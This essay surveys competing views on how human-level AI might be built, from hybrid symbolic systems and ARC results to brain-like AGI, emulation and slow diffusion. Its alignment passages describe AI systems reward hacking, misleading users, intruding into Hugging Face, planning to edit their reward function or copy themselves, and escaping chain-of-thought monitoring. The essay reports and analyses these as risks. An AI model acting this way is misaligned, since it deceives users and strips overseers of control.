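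Current systems already learn from experience during reinforcement learning, but this normally stops before release, when the developer fixes the connection strengths. The system can still use what it reads or writes during a task, but nothing from the task changes the network. Letting the network keep learning is difficult. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks gradually lost their ability to learn. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units preserved this ability. Their networks were much smaller than today's language models, so the remedy may not work as well at that scale.

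### Marcus's symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable outside the range of their training examples. His 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* describes a system that labelled an apple as an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it. Another system mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough.

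Marcus's explanation goes back to his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). Suppose a simple network with a separate output unit for each digit learns to copy binary numbers. All its training examples are even, so the last digit is always 0. Given 1111, the network tends to produce 1110, because nothing in training required the last unit to output a 1. A person would guess the rule that the output equals the input. This rule contains a variable, a placeholder that can stand for any number, and Marcus thinks intelligence needs operations on variables as well as learned associations.

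Marcus therefore proposed a hybrid in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Neural networks would handle perception and translate what they detect into symbols, such as "on(bottle, shelf)". Symbolic software would store these facts, update them as things change and apply rules, such as that whatever is on a shelf falls if the shelf collapses. The system would start with some knowledge of objects, space and time, as Marcus believes infants do. In an earlier talk, reported in O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot*, he argued that recognising faces and speech is one kind of problem, and that common sense, planning and analogy may need other methods.

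Marcus's proposal combines two of MTAIR's paths, the statistical-symbolic hybrid and the cognitive-science approach. The MTAIR team had no good way to estimate when the software for either would be ready. It assumed that both are more likely to work if marginal intelligence improvements are easy, and that hybrids are less likely to work the more one believes the bitter lesson. That lesson is a strong argument against writing down millions of facts by hand, but a weaker one against general machinery for handling variables, because a system could learn the contents from data. AlphaProof combines a network that learns with a symbolic proof checker in this way, so Marcus can cite it as evidence for his view as fairly as Silver and Sutton can for theirs.

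### Chollet's efficient learner

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers have been measuring skill at particular tasks when they should measure the ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A program that plays well may lack that ability, because its developers can give it that skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

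Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. In his formal measure, the credit for mastering a task is roughly proportional to

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is, loosely, how much the task demands beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. A test of skill rates them equally, while Chollet's measure rates the quick learner far higher.

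Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of things like objects and counting. He thought language models would do badly because they rely on familiar patterns. *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the example of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle. Language models tended to give the standard answer even to altered versions in which it was wrong. Developers later fixed the errors on particular prompts, but small changes to the wording could bring them back.

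He proposes combining deep learning with program search. The rule behind an ARC puzzle can be a short program, such as "find the largest shape and colour it blue". A search tries different combinations of operations until one reproduces all the examples. With 100 available operations, there are 10 billion possible five-step programs, which makes blind search slow. If a trained network narrows the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 3,125 programs remain. The system can also save useful pieces of successful programs and reuse them to shorten later searches.

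### How many researchers share the doubt

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report by a panel of 24 researchers. According to AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the panel's main reasons: present systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously and have no structured memory of past events.

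The figure shows that the doubt is common, but not exactly how common. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and only 19% in corporate research, where developers build the largest systems. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% embodied AI, so the 76% may describe a self-selected part of the sample. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, since it may or may not cover a language model that runs code. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, when systems trained by RL to reason were still new.

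Many respondents seem to agree with Marcus in particular. Of those who estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% said at least half. It's hard to know what they meant, because there is no agreed way to measure such a share.

An earlier survey gives some idea of how well researchers can predict which methods will matter. In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. PT-AI, the website of the philosophy conference, lists 107 as computer scientists, 20 as philosophers and 14 as psychologists or cognitive scientists.

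For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents for the "research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI". They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could select several approaches, and the table shows some of the results.

| Approach | Share who selected it |
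|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by modelling the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |

Neural networks, hardware and data, the main ingredients of scaling, each received fewer votes than cognitive science. Over the following decade, they produced most of the progress in AI, and cognitive science contributed much less. This is a reason to give the AAAI figure limited weight, but it does not show that the respondents were wrong. They were asked about HLMI, which does not exist yet, and the last steps toward it may need different methods from the earlier ones. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant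 correlation between the approaches people selected and when they expected HLMI.

### What happened on Chollet's tests

Chollet designed ARC to expose a weakness of deep learning, so the results bear directly on his argument. The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, no longer distinguish leading systems from people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives 98% for Google's model, at $0.52 a puzzle.

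ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules, often several that interact. Chollet and colleagues introduced it in May 2025 in the paper *ARC-AGI-2* and reported that the best systems scored about 3%. Nine months later, Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think, which uses extra compute on each problem, had scored 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it efficiently. People can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the best AI score as 0.37% in its March version and 0.50% in its April revision. On July 24, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

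GPT-6 Astra received two scores on September 3, which the foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each score comes from a different harness, the software that passes observations from the test to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model, so this is the score to compare with those of other systems. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the material available to a model as it works. OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

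Even by the lower score, performance rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. Chollet's own theory suggests caution, because developers can create large numbers of similar puzzles and games and train their systems on them. Keeping the test games secret prevents a system from memorising the answers, but not from practising the type of problem, so part of the improvement may come from such practice. Astra still had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, however, so it is now hard to maintain that systems based on deep learning cannot handle a rule they have never seen.

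Astra's scores differed by 37 points with the same underlying model, which suggests that many of the remaining failures came from how the system kept track of earlier events. Engineers could improve this without a new theory of intelligence. OpenAI's features are part of the system's general ability if they work equally well on other long tasks. But if they suit these games especially well, some of the credit belongs to the engineers, and their contribution would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's measure.

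### Whether present systems have absorbed the missing methods

Some of the critics reply that the successful systems are no longer pure language models. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was searching through possible chains of thought for one that solved the puzzle. This would be a form of program search guided by a neural network, but he was guessing, because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. Marcus argued similarly in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), pointing out that such models do better when they can write and run code. Silver and Sutton can likewise point to the systems' use of RL.

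LeCun concedes less. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that in September he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

The claim that companies have absorbed symbolic methods is partly right, since models that run code do rely on symbolic software. But companies added these methods while continuing to scale, and Google DeepMind counts them among "current methods". Marcus and DeepMind can therefore each count the same system as a success for their own view. Their disagreement matters only where it leads them to make different predictions.

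The clearest remaining difference is in learning on the job. Someone who has worked at a company for six months usually knows a lot that nobody wrote down. A system with fixed connection strengths can only store what it learns as notes or other records. Astra's results suggest that good context management can help a lot in a game, but a game is much shorter than six months of work. If systems with better notes come to match experienced employees, the continual learning Sutton wants is unnecessary for HLMI. If they still make beginners' mistakes after months in a job, Sutton is probably right that HLMI requires it.

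LeCun's objection is harder to test in this way. Clumsy robots would not count against HLMI, because its definition excludes manual work. An AI system that plans a building site needs to predict what will happen there, but it might learn enough from text, images and engineering software without a JEPA.

### What the proposals imply for alignment

LeCun expects his design to be controllable because its objectives would be built in. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a violation of fixed limits on behaviour. The other part, the critic, is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. Since the machine chooses actions to minimise cost, a guardrail in the intrinsic cost would affect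 every plan. Users could not talk the machine out of that guardrail, as they sometimes can with rules a language model learned in training.

The difficulty is deciding what to hard-wire. A speed limit is easy to write as code, but engineers would probably have to train a detector to recognize harm to a person. The actor would search for plans with a low predicted cost, including plans that the detector wrongly rates as harmless, which is a form of reward hacking. The critic could also make bad predictions in situations unlike those it trained on. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, considers designing the intrinsic cost a hard, unsolved problem.

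Another advantage of symbolic parts is that engineers can read them. AAAI's panel sees considerable promise in combining machine learning with formal reasoning, notably for safety and transparency. Software can sometimes prove that a system following certain rules will never enter a forbidden state. But the proof applies only to the symbols, which a network assigns to the situation. A proof that a robot never drives into anything labelled "person" does not protect someone the network labels as a box. Size is another obstacle, because people may understand every line of a large program produced by Chollet's search without understanding what the whole program will do.

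The main reasons for optimism about language models are that they start with human concepts and reason in human words. Silver and Sutton's proposal would weaken both. An agent that learned mostly from measured results might develop concepts and reasoning that people find hard to follow. It would also keep changing after release, so tests of the released version would gradually become less relevant. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer opportunities to intervene and might be harder to interpret, but they also see safety benefits. An agent could notice that people were unhappy and adjust its behaviour, people could correct its reward step by step, and the slowness of physical experiments would limit how fast it improved.

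Step-by-step correction works only while the feedback is accurate. An agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction can gain by misleading the user, as Alex does in Cotra's story. But the worry about losing human text rests on the assumption that learning from it strongly constrains models' behavior now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from models that had learned from human text. Learning from experience would probably make an existing problem worse rather than create a new one.

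If any of these critics is right, HLMI may also arrive through a method that safety researchers have barely studied. Monitors that read chains of thought would be useless for a JEPA planner, which does not reason in words. There might be little time to develop replacements, because the compute for the new method would already be available. This risk is smaller if the method builds on existing ones. All four proposals keep neural networks or are compatible with them, so some techniques for inspecting networks should still work. Restricting a system's access and watching its actions do not depend on how it works inside. Researchers could also study early versions, as they can now study JEPA planners on simple control tasks, if the laboratory that made the breakthrough let outsiders see them.

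## The view that the brain is the design to copy

The brain is the only proven example of general intelligence, so some researchers expect the first HLMI to copy it. They differ on how much of the brain it will copy. Steven Byrnes expects engineers to work out the brain's learning algorithm and write it as ordinary software, without imitating individual nerve cells. Neuromorphic engineers would copy only the brain's low-level parts, while whole brain emulation would also copy their arrangement. The more closely a machine copies the brain, the more biological data its builders need, and the more likely the machine is to have human motives as well as human ability.

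### A learner and its drives

Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence rests on a fairly simple algorithm that language models lack. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without another kind of being assigning them tasks, and he thinks language models will never manage this. All eight billion people have essentially the same brain design, which fits in a small genome and can learn industrial design as readily as farming. Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works.

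On this account, innate drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain that make pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good. The cortex does not determine what a person wants. In AI terms, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function, and the rest of the brain learns by reinforcement learning.

Suppose a hungry child sees biscuits on a high shelf. A learned model of the world predicts that climbing on a chair would bring them within reach. A critic, trained by earlier rewards, estimates how good that would be, and the child acts on the plan with the best estimate. The reward from eating the biscuits then corrects the critic's estimate upward, or pain corrects it downward if the chair tips over. LeCun's proposed machine has a similar world model and critic, with a hard-wired intrinsic cost in place of drives such as hunger.

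Since the brain's learning algorithm is separate from its drives, engineers could copy the algorithm and give it entirely different drives. The resulting system might learn as well as a person but share none of a person's goals.

### Why Byrnes expects a sudden and cheap arrival

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card, or something like it, could train a human-level system from scratch. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. He thinks researchers would in practice use about ten H100 chips, which together perform roughly 10^16 operations a second at full speed and would finish the training in about 23 days. His guess depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the post.

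He also expects that it will take very little work to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence, which he defines as a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research over at most about two years. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, estimates millions of person-years for the same step.

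The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. A language model becomes useful early by imitating text, and Byrnes thinks it then struggles to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing board games against itself. By the time such a system could use language and do original work, its builders would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then add neurons, run it faster and let copies share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. Byrnes therefore thinks that, with the right algorithm, further gains in intelligence are easy near human level. His argument does not depend on AI systems improving themselves, though he thinks they could shorten the process further.

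He estimates that its arrival is "probably 5–25 years" away, but has little confidence in this. If he is right about the compute, tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence once the method is known, and monitoring large data centres would do little to stop them. He expects superintelligence to appear before anyone makes serious use of the method.

In a comment under the post, a reader who expects a slower takeoff replies that weaker versions would come first. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have an inefficient version that needs a huge cluster and is already automating large parts of AI research. The reader adds that a simple core does not guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them took many years of research.

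The commenter also cites AlphaZero as evidence against Byrnes. Each tenfold increase in compute seems to have raised its playing strength by two to four standard deviations of human Go skill. At that rate, the 5.5 standard deviations between a skilled player and a strongly superhuman one would take perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI systems that match top humans more generally, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same rise would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

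Byrnes had challenged his critics to name a bottleneck that would allow the new method to do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence. The commenter answered that early versions might be inefficient, needing a thousand times more compute than a human lifetime of learning, and that closing that gap would take time. This is a good answer, because new methods seldom work at their most efficient from the start, and companies with large data centres would have good reason to try a promising one at scale. But it does not rule out a fast takeoff, because the data centres already exist.

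Byrnes's forecast also assumes that language models will not reach HLMI first. Their 2026 results on hard mathematics and unfamiliar games make that assumption less certain, but none of those tests resembles founding and running a company unaided.

### Why brain-like AGI could be harder to align

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes agrees that the language models of the time seemed fairly nice and probably were not secretly scheming. He attributes this to pretraining, which turns predictions of what a person would write into the model's own behaviour, so the model picks up human habits along with human skills.

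He gives made-up figures for a difficult proof. An untrained network might produce the correct answer with probability 10^−50. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on feedback raises it to 1%, and RL on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability increases. If figures like these are right, RL mostly selects among behaviours the model has already learned from people.

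Brains learn differently. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. Most people also want to fit in and to be kind, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. A system without such drives would learn just as much about people, but would use that knowledge like any other fact about its surroundings. He therefore expects brain-like AGI to be ruthless by default and to act kindly only as long as kindness serves its goals.

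The developers would have to prevent this by writing a suitable reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one. A reward for seeming harmless could teach the system to hide harm, as in Cotra's story. Even a good reward function would not be enough, because the critic only approximates it. If the critic gives a high score to a plan to edit the reward function or copy the system to another computer, experience will correct the critic too late to stop the plan.

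Continual learning also makes an AI system harder to oversee. Many alignment plans use a weaker, trusted system to check samples of a stronger one's work. If the stronger system has spent six months planning a company, its latest decision depends on everything it has learned since the start. To judge that decision, the checker would have to redo most of the project, and its own aims might change in the process.

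Byrnes is not completely pessimistic, because programmers would choose the machine's drives directly, which no one could do for humans. He thinks the genome builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. If researchers could learn what those lines do, they might write something similar for a machine, and he is working on this.

The commenter's reply also applies here. Developers could train a brain-like system partly by imitation, even if brains learn differently, and they would probably do so to get useful results sooner. The system would then start with some human habits, but later RL could gradually remove them. Byrnes suspects that this is already happening to language models as developers train them harder for success. The intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced largely to reward hacking, is consistent with this. The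 possibility of imitation is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a brain-like system would arrive suddenly than to stop worrying about alignment.

### What whole brain emulation requires

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary simulates the writer. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, so it would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none.

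MTAIR counts this path to HLMI as successful if the model behaves like some human being, even if it is not a faithful copy of a particular person. It compares this to simulating realistic weather, which is much easier than forecasting next month's weather. The builders still have to meet several requirements.

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Recording the brain's activity is a separate task that requires a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by September 2025 researchers had made much more progress on mapping wiring than on recording activity.

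| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest simultaneous recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half the nervous system |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons |
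| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small regions, in patients |

Most of the recordings track calcium, which changes too slowly to show every signal a neuron sends, and the million mouse neurons were sampled only twice a second. Physical limits may prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a mammalian brain. Those limits don't apply to mapping dead tissue, which researchers can image for as long as they like.

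The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish maps. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Today's methods would cost even more because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. A human map would also fill at least two billion terabytes before compression. Expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the connections, may lead to a cheaper method. One team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a small block in 6.5 hours in enough detail to trace its neurons.

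A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or with what effect, because electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine this. The best evidence that wiring might still be enough is a 2024 model of the fruit fly brain by Philip Shiu, who is also an author of the 2025 report, and colleagues. It has more than 127,000 very simple neurons. The strength of each connection depends on the number of synapses in the map, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical messenger that earlier work had predicted for the neuron. The team scaled all the connections by a single number, which they set using one known feeding response. Of 164 predictions they could compare with experiments, 91% were correct.

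This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the team concentrated on the circuits for feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well. All the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out most of the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

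Such omissions are central to a dispute about what MTAIR calls side channels, which are ways for parts of the brain to affect each other besides the obvious connections. Some people expect many of them, because evolution can keep any design that works, however untidy. Others argue that neurons exist to process signals, so evolution should have favoured parts whose output depends reliably on a few inputs. If there are few side channels, researchers could model each type of neuron separately, connect the models and expect the right behaviour to appear. If there are many, they would have to find and measure every important one. To check the result, they would also need to understand what each region does, which could add many years.

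The evidence so far does not settle the dispute. The fly model's success suggests that side channels matter little for quick reflexes. But chemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical signalling peptides, and researchers can monitor only a few in a living animal. Hunger, sleep and mood depend heavily on such chemicals, so an emulation that left them out might reason fairly well and still have abnormal motives. The most direct test is to measure wiring and activity in the same animal. One group has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish for two hours, and in 2025 it expected to release that fish's wiring map in about a year.

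Simulating a simplified mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP per second, which one modern chip can supply, but also one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest chip holds. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need about 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, or 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each. Moving data between the chips would be a further bottleneck. These figures assume simple neurons. If the chemistry inside each cell also had to be modeled, the simulation could take vastly more computation, just as simulating every transistor in a calculator takes far more work than doing the sum. Researchers have run simulations of nearly human size on large clusters, but these lacked a real brain's wiring and served as tests of the computers.

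A brain model needs a body and an environment, because without senses or muscles it would have nothing to respond to. One team has built a virtual fruit fly body with 65 segments that can walk, see and follow a scent around obstacles. Another virtual fly can walk and fly, but an ordinary artificial neural network controls it. Few projects have linked a realistic body to a whole-brain model.

Many people find the idea of copying a human brain disturbing or wrong, and MTAIR expects this to reduce funding even if the technology works. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Mouse research depends on public money. A $33 million project to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain seems to have suffered when the US National Institutes of Health changed its priorities in 2025, though the work apparently continued.

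Together, these requirements make a human emulation unlikely to be the first HLMI unless AI greatly speeds up the work. AI has already helped by improving tracing software, which is one of the main reasons costs have fallen.

### Which brain-based technology would come first

The safety case for emulation is that nobody would have to specify human values, because the copied brain would already contain them. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Daniel Eth, 2017) compares emulation with neuromorphic AGI and AGI designed from scratch, and reports Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AGI is the least safe of the three. It would be messier than a system designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align, and it would lack human safeguards such as compassion.

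This makes partial success dangerous. While trying to emulate a brain, researchers might learn enough about its parts to build something intelligent before they could copy a whole person. In MTAIR, whether this happens depends on how much change a brain design can tolerate. If almost any large change ruins its abilities, only a complete copy will work, and neuromorphic AGI will not appear along the way. If the design can tolerate large changes, neuromorphic AGI probably will appear. Having many side channels would make that more likely by delaying emulation, but it might also make the brain less tolerant of changes.

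Byrnes's version needs even less biology, since researchers would have to understand the learning algorithm but not the details of the cells. If he is right that the cortex is simple and the drives are separate from it, researchers could learn to copy human ability well before they knew how to copy compassion.

Eth would prefer emulation to come first. He accepts that more powerful AGI, built from the ground up, would probably follow, but he thinks emulated people would handle the transition to it better than biological humans because they could be more intelligent and think faster. However, their speed could also make that AGI arrive sooner, especially if rival groups of emulations were competing.

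Eth recommends developing nanoscale neural probes to make emulation more likely. These would be tiny particles or robots that enter a living brain and monitor every neuron in a large circuit, along with many of its chemical signals. He argues that much of the brain's information processing takes place inside cells, so emulation is unlikely without such probes. Developing them would therefore favour emulation over neuromorphic AGI.

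The conclusion depends on whether neuromorphic engineers need the probes too. If they do not, they might succeed in 2045, while emulation takes ten years from the arrival of the probes. Probes in 2030 would then bring emulation in 2040, before the neuromorphic engineers succeed, but probes in 2040 would delay it until 2050. If neuromorphic engineers also need the probes but take only five years after getting them, they will succeed first whether the probes arrive in 2030 or 2040. MTAIR's model, which Eth later helped to build, assumes that both paths need the same scanning technology and that the neuromorphic path is quicker afterwards. On that assumption, earlier probes would bring both forward without changing their order.

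One reader of Eth's summary of the paper suggested connecting an artificial cortex to a living brain, so that a person's memories and abilities would gradually move across as the brain aged. Eth answered that this would still require a detailed understanding of the brain, and probably nanotechnology for the connection. If that understanding fell short, he said, the person would end up as something closer to a neuromorphic AGI. Another reader objected that biologists usually study tiny structures without nanotechnology. Eth replied that any technology with parts between 1 and 100 nanometres counts, including much of biotechnology. His definition is standard, but it makes the recommendation less specific, since ordinary progress in biology would then supply some of the probes.

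Research since 2017 only partly supports Eth's view. Expansion microscopy and cheaper electron microscopy have improved the mapping of dead brain tissue without probes. But researchers still cannot follow most chemical signals in a living brain, which is what Eth wanted the probes to do. Meanwhile, AGI built from the ground up has attracted far more money and people than either of the other two paths, so the order in which brain-based technologies arrive may matter less than he expected.

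## The view that many specialised systems will spread slowly

Scaling up, finding a missing method and copying the brain are all ways to build a machine with general ability. Some writers doubt that there will be a single machine of this kind, or that it would change the world quickly if there were. HLMI can by definition consist of many programs, and these writers expect its abilities to be spread across many systems, which different organisations will own and take years to put to use. They base their arguments on how AI systems fit together, where ability comes from and how long society takes to adopt a technology. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

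### Services in place of an agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as a mind, a single agent that pursues its own goals. He starts instead from how people make AI systems and what they use them for. Research and development produces a system, and the system provides a service by performing some task. In one of his examples, a translation system may need a lot of knowledge about the world to choose the right word, but its task is still only to translate the text it is given.

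Drexler calls the end point Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Its generality comes from services that develop new services. For example, a hospital that wants a program to detect a rare disease in scans describes the need to a development service, which uses other services to collect images, propose designs, and train and test several candidates. Hospital staff then approve the best one. If the services together can do this for nearly any task, they meet the definition of HLMI, even though nobody has built an agent with a general goal. Agents would still exist, but as one kind of product among others.

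Progress under CAIS could be fast. Much AI research consists of tasks that services could take over, so better services would help develop the next ones faster. The improvement would happen across an industry's tools instead of inside one program that rewrites itself. Drexler thinks this gives people more opportunities for control, because they can limit what information and resources each service receives and use some services to check others.

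Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. On his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he has argued since 2008 that a mind's ability comes mostly from many separate tools, skills and pieces of knowledge, much as a city's wealth comes from its many trades. If ability depends equally on 1,000 parts, a brilliant insight that doubles the quality of ten of them raises average quality by 1%. A single project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world through such an insight, which is one reason Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about sudden jumps in ability.

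Language models are a problem for Hanson's view, because one training method gave them skill in translation, programming and law together. He can reply that most of the skill came from text that millions of people had accumulated. That is a fair point about the skill's origin, but a company that trains on the text still gets all of these skills at once.

### Invention, application and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They expect it to keep improving, perhaps without limit, and by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything. But they claim that a long series of steps separates a new ability from its effects, and that each step has its own speed limit.

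*AI as Normal Technology* calls a new method, such as the language model, an invention. Innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, sometimes after changes in law and in how firms work. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk of the same title illustrate the steps with language models (invention), an AI code editor (innovation), individuals who make simple apps for themselves (adoption), and a world in which such personal software is common (diffusion).

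Where errors have serious consequences, the steps can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Caution makes sense because a system can do well in testing and fail in use. A sepsis detector sold by Epic, a medical software company, did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

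Products that have to learn from the real world also develop slowly. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the argument, contrasts AlphaZero, which needed three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess, with Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development goes back 20 years and required careful road trials at each stage. Offices pose a milder version of this problem, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and a system may have to learn it separately in each one.

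Narayanan and Kapoor think Sutton's bitter lesson holds for methods but not for products. The recommender systems of social media companies use general learning methods, but the software around them can include about a million lines of code that engineers wrote by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on test scores for the same reason. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge that a language model can recall and is a poor measure of how well it could prepare a case.

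### How factories took to the electric motor

The main historical support for this view comes from the economist Paul David. In the late 1980s, economists could not explain why productivity was growing slowly while computers spread through American business. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, found a precedent in the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. In an earlier version of the paper, David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

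Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and his first central generating stations from the early 1880s. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work, only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century. Electricity supplied under 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900, according to *The Productivity Paradox*, an unsigned summary.

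A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. Some machines had to stand close to the engine, so the layout depended more on its position than on the order of the work. According to History News Network, owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained almost nothing.

The gains came when owners gave each worker a small motor. They could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order the product needed them, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers now made more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts. Owners had to find all this out by experiment, one industry at a time.

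Nearly 40 years passed between the first central power station and the productivity gains from electrification. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the decade before. David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of this acceleration. That half, 2.5 points a year, compounds over ten years to 28% more output from the same inputs.

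### What has to carry over to AI

The analogy holds only if most of the gain from AI depends on reorganising work, so that adding AI to an existing job achieves little. It also requires that people have to discover the new organisation by slow trial and error, and that AI can't do much of that for them.

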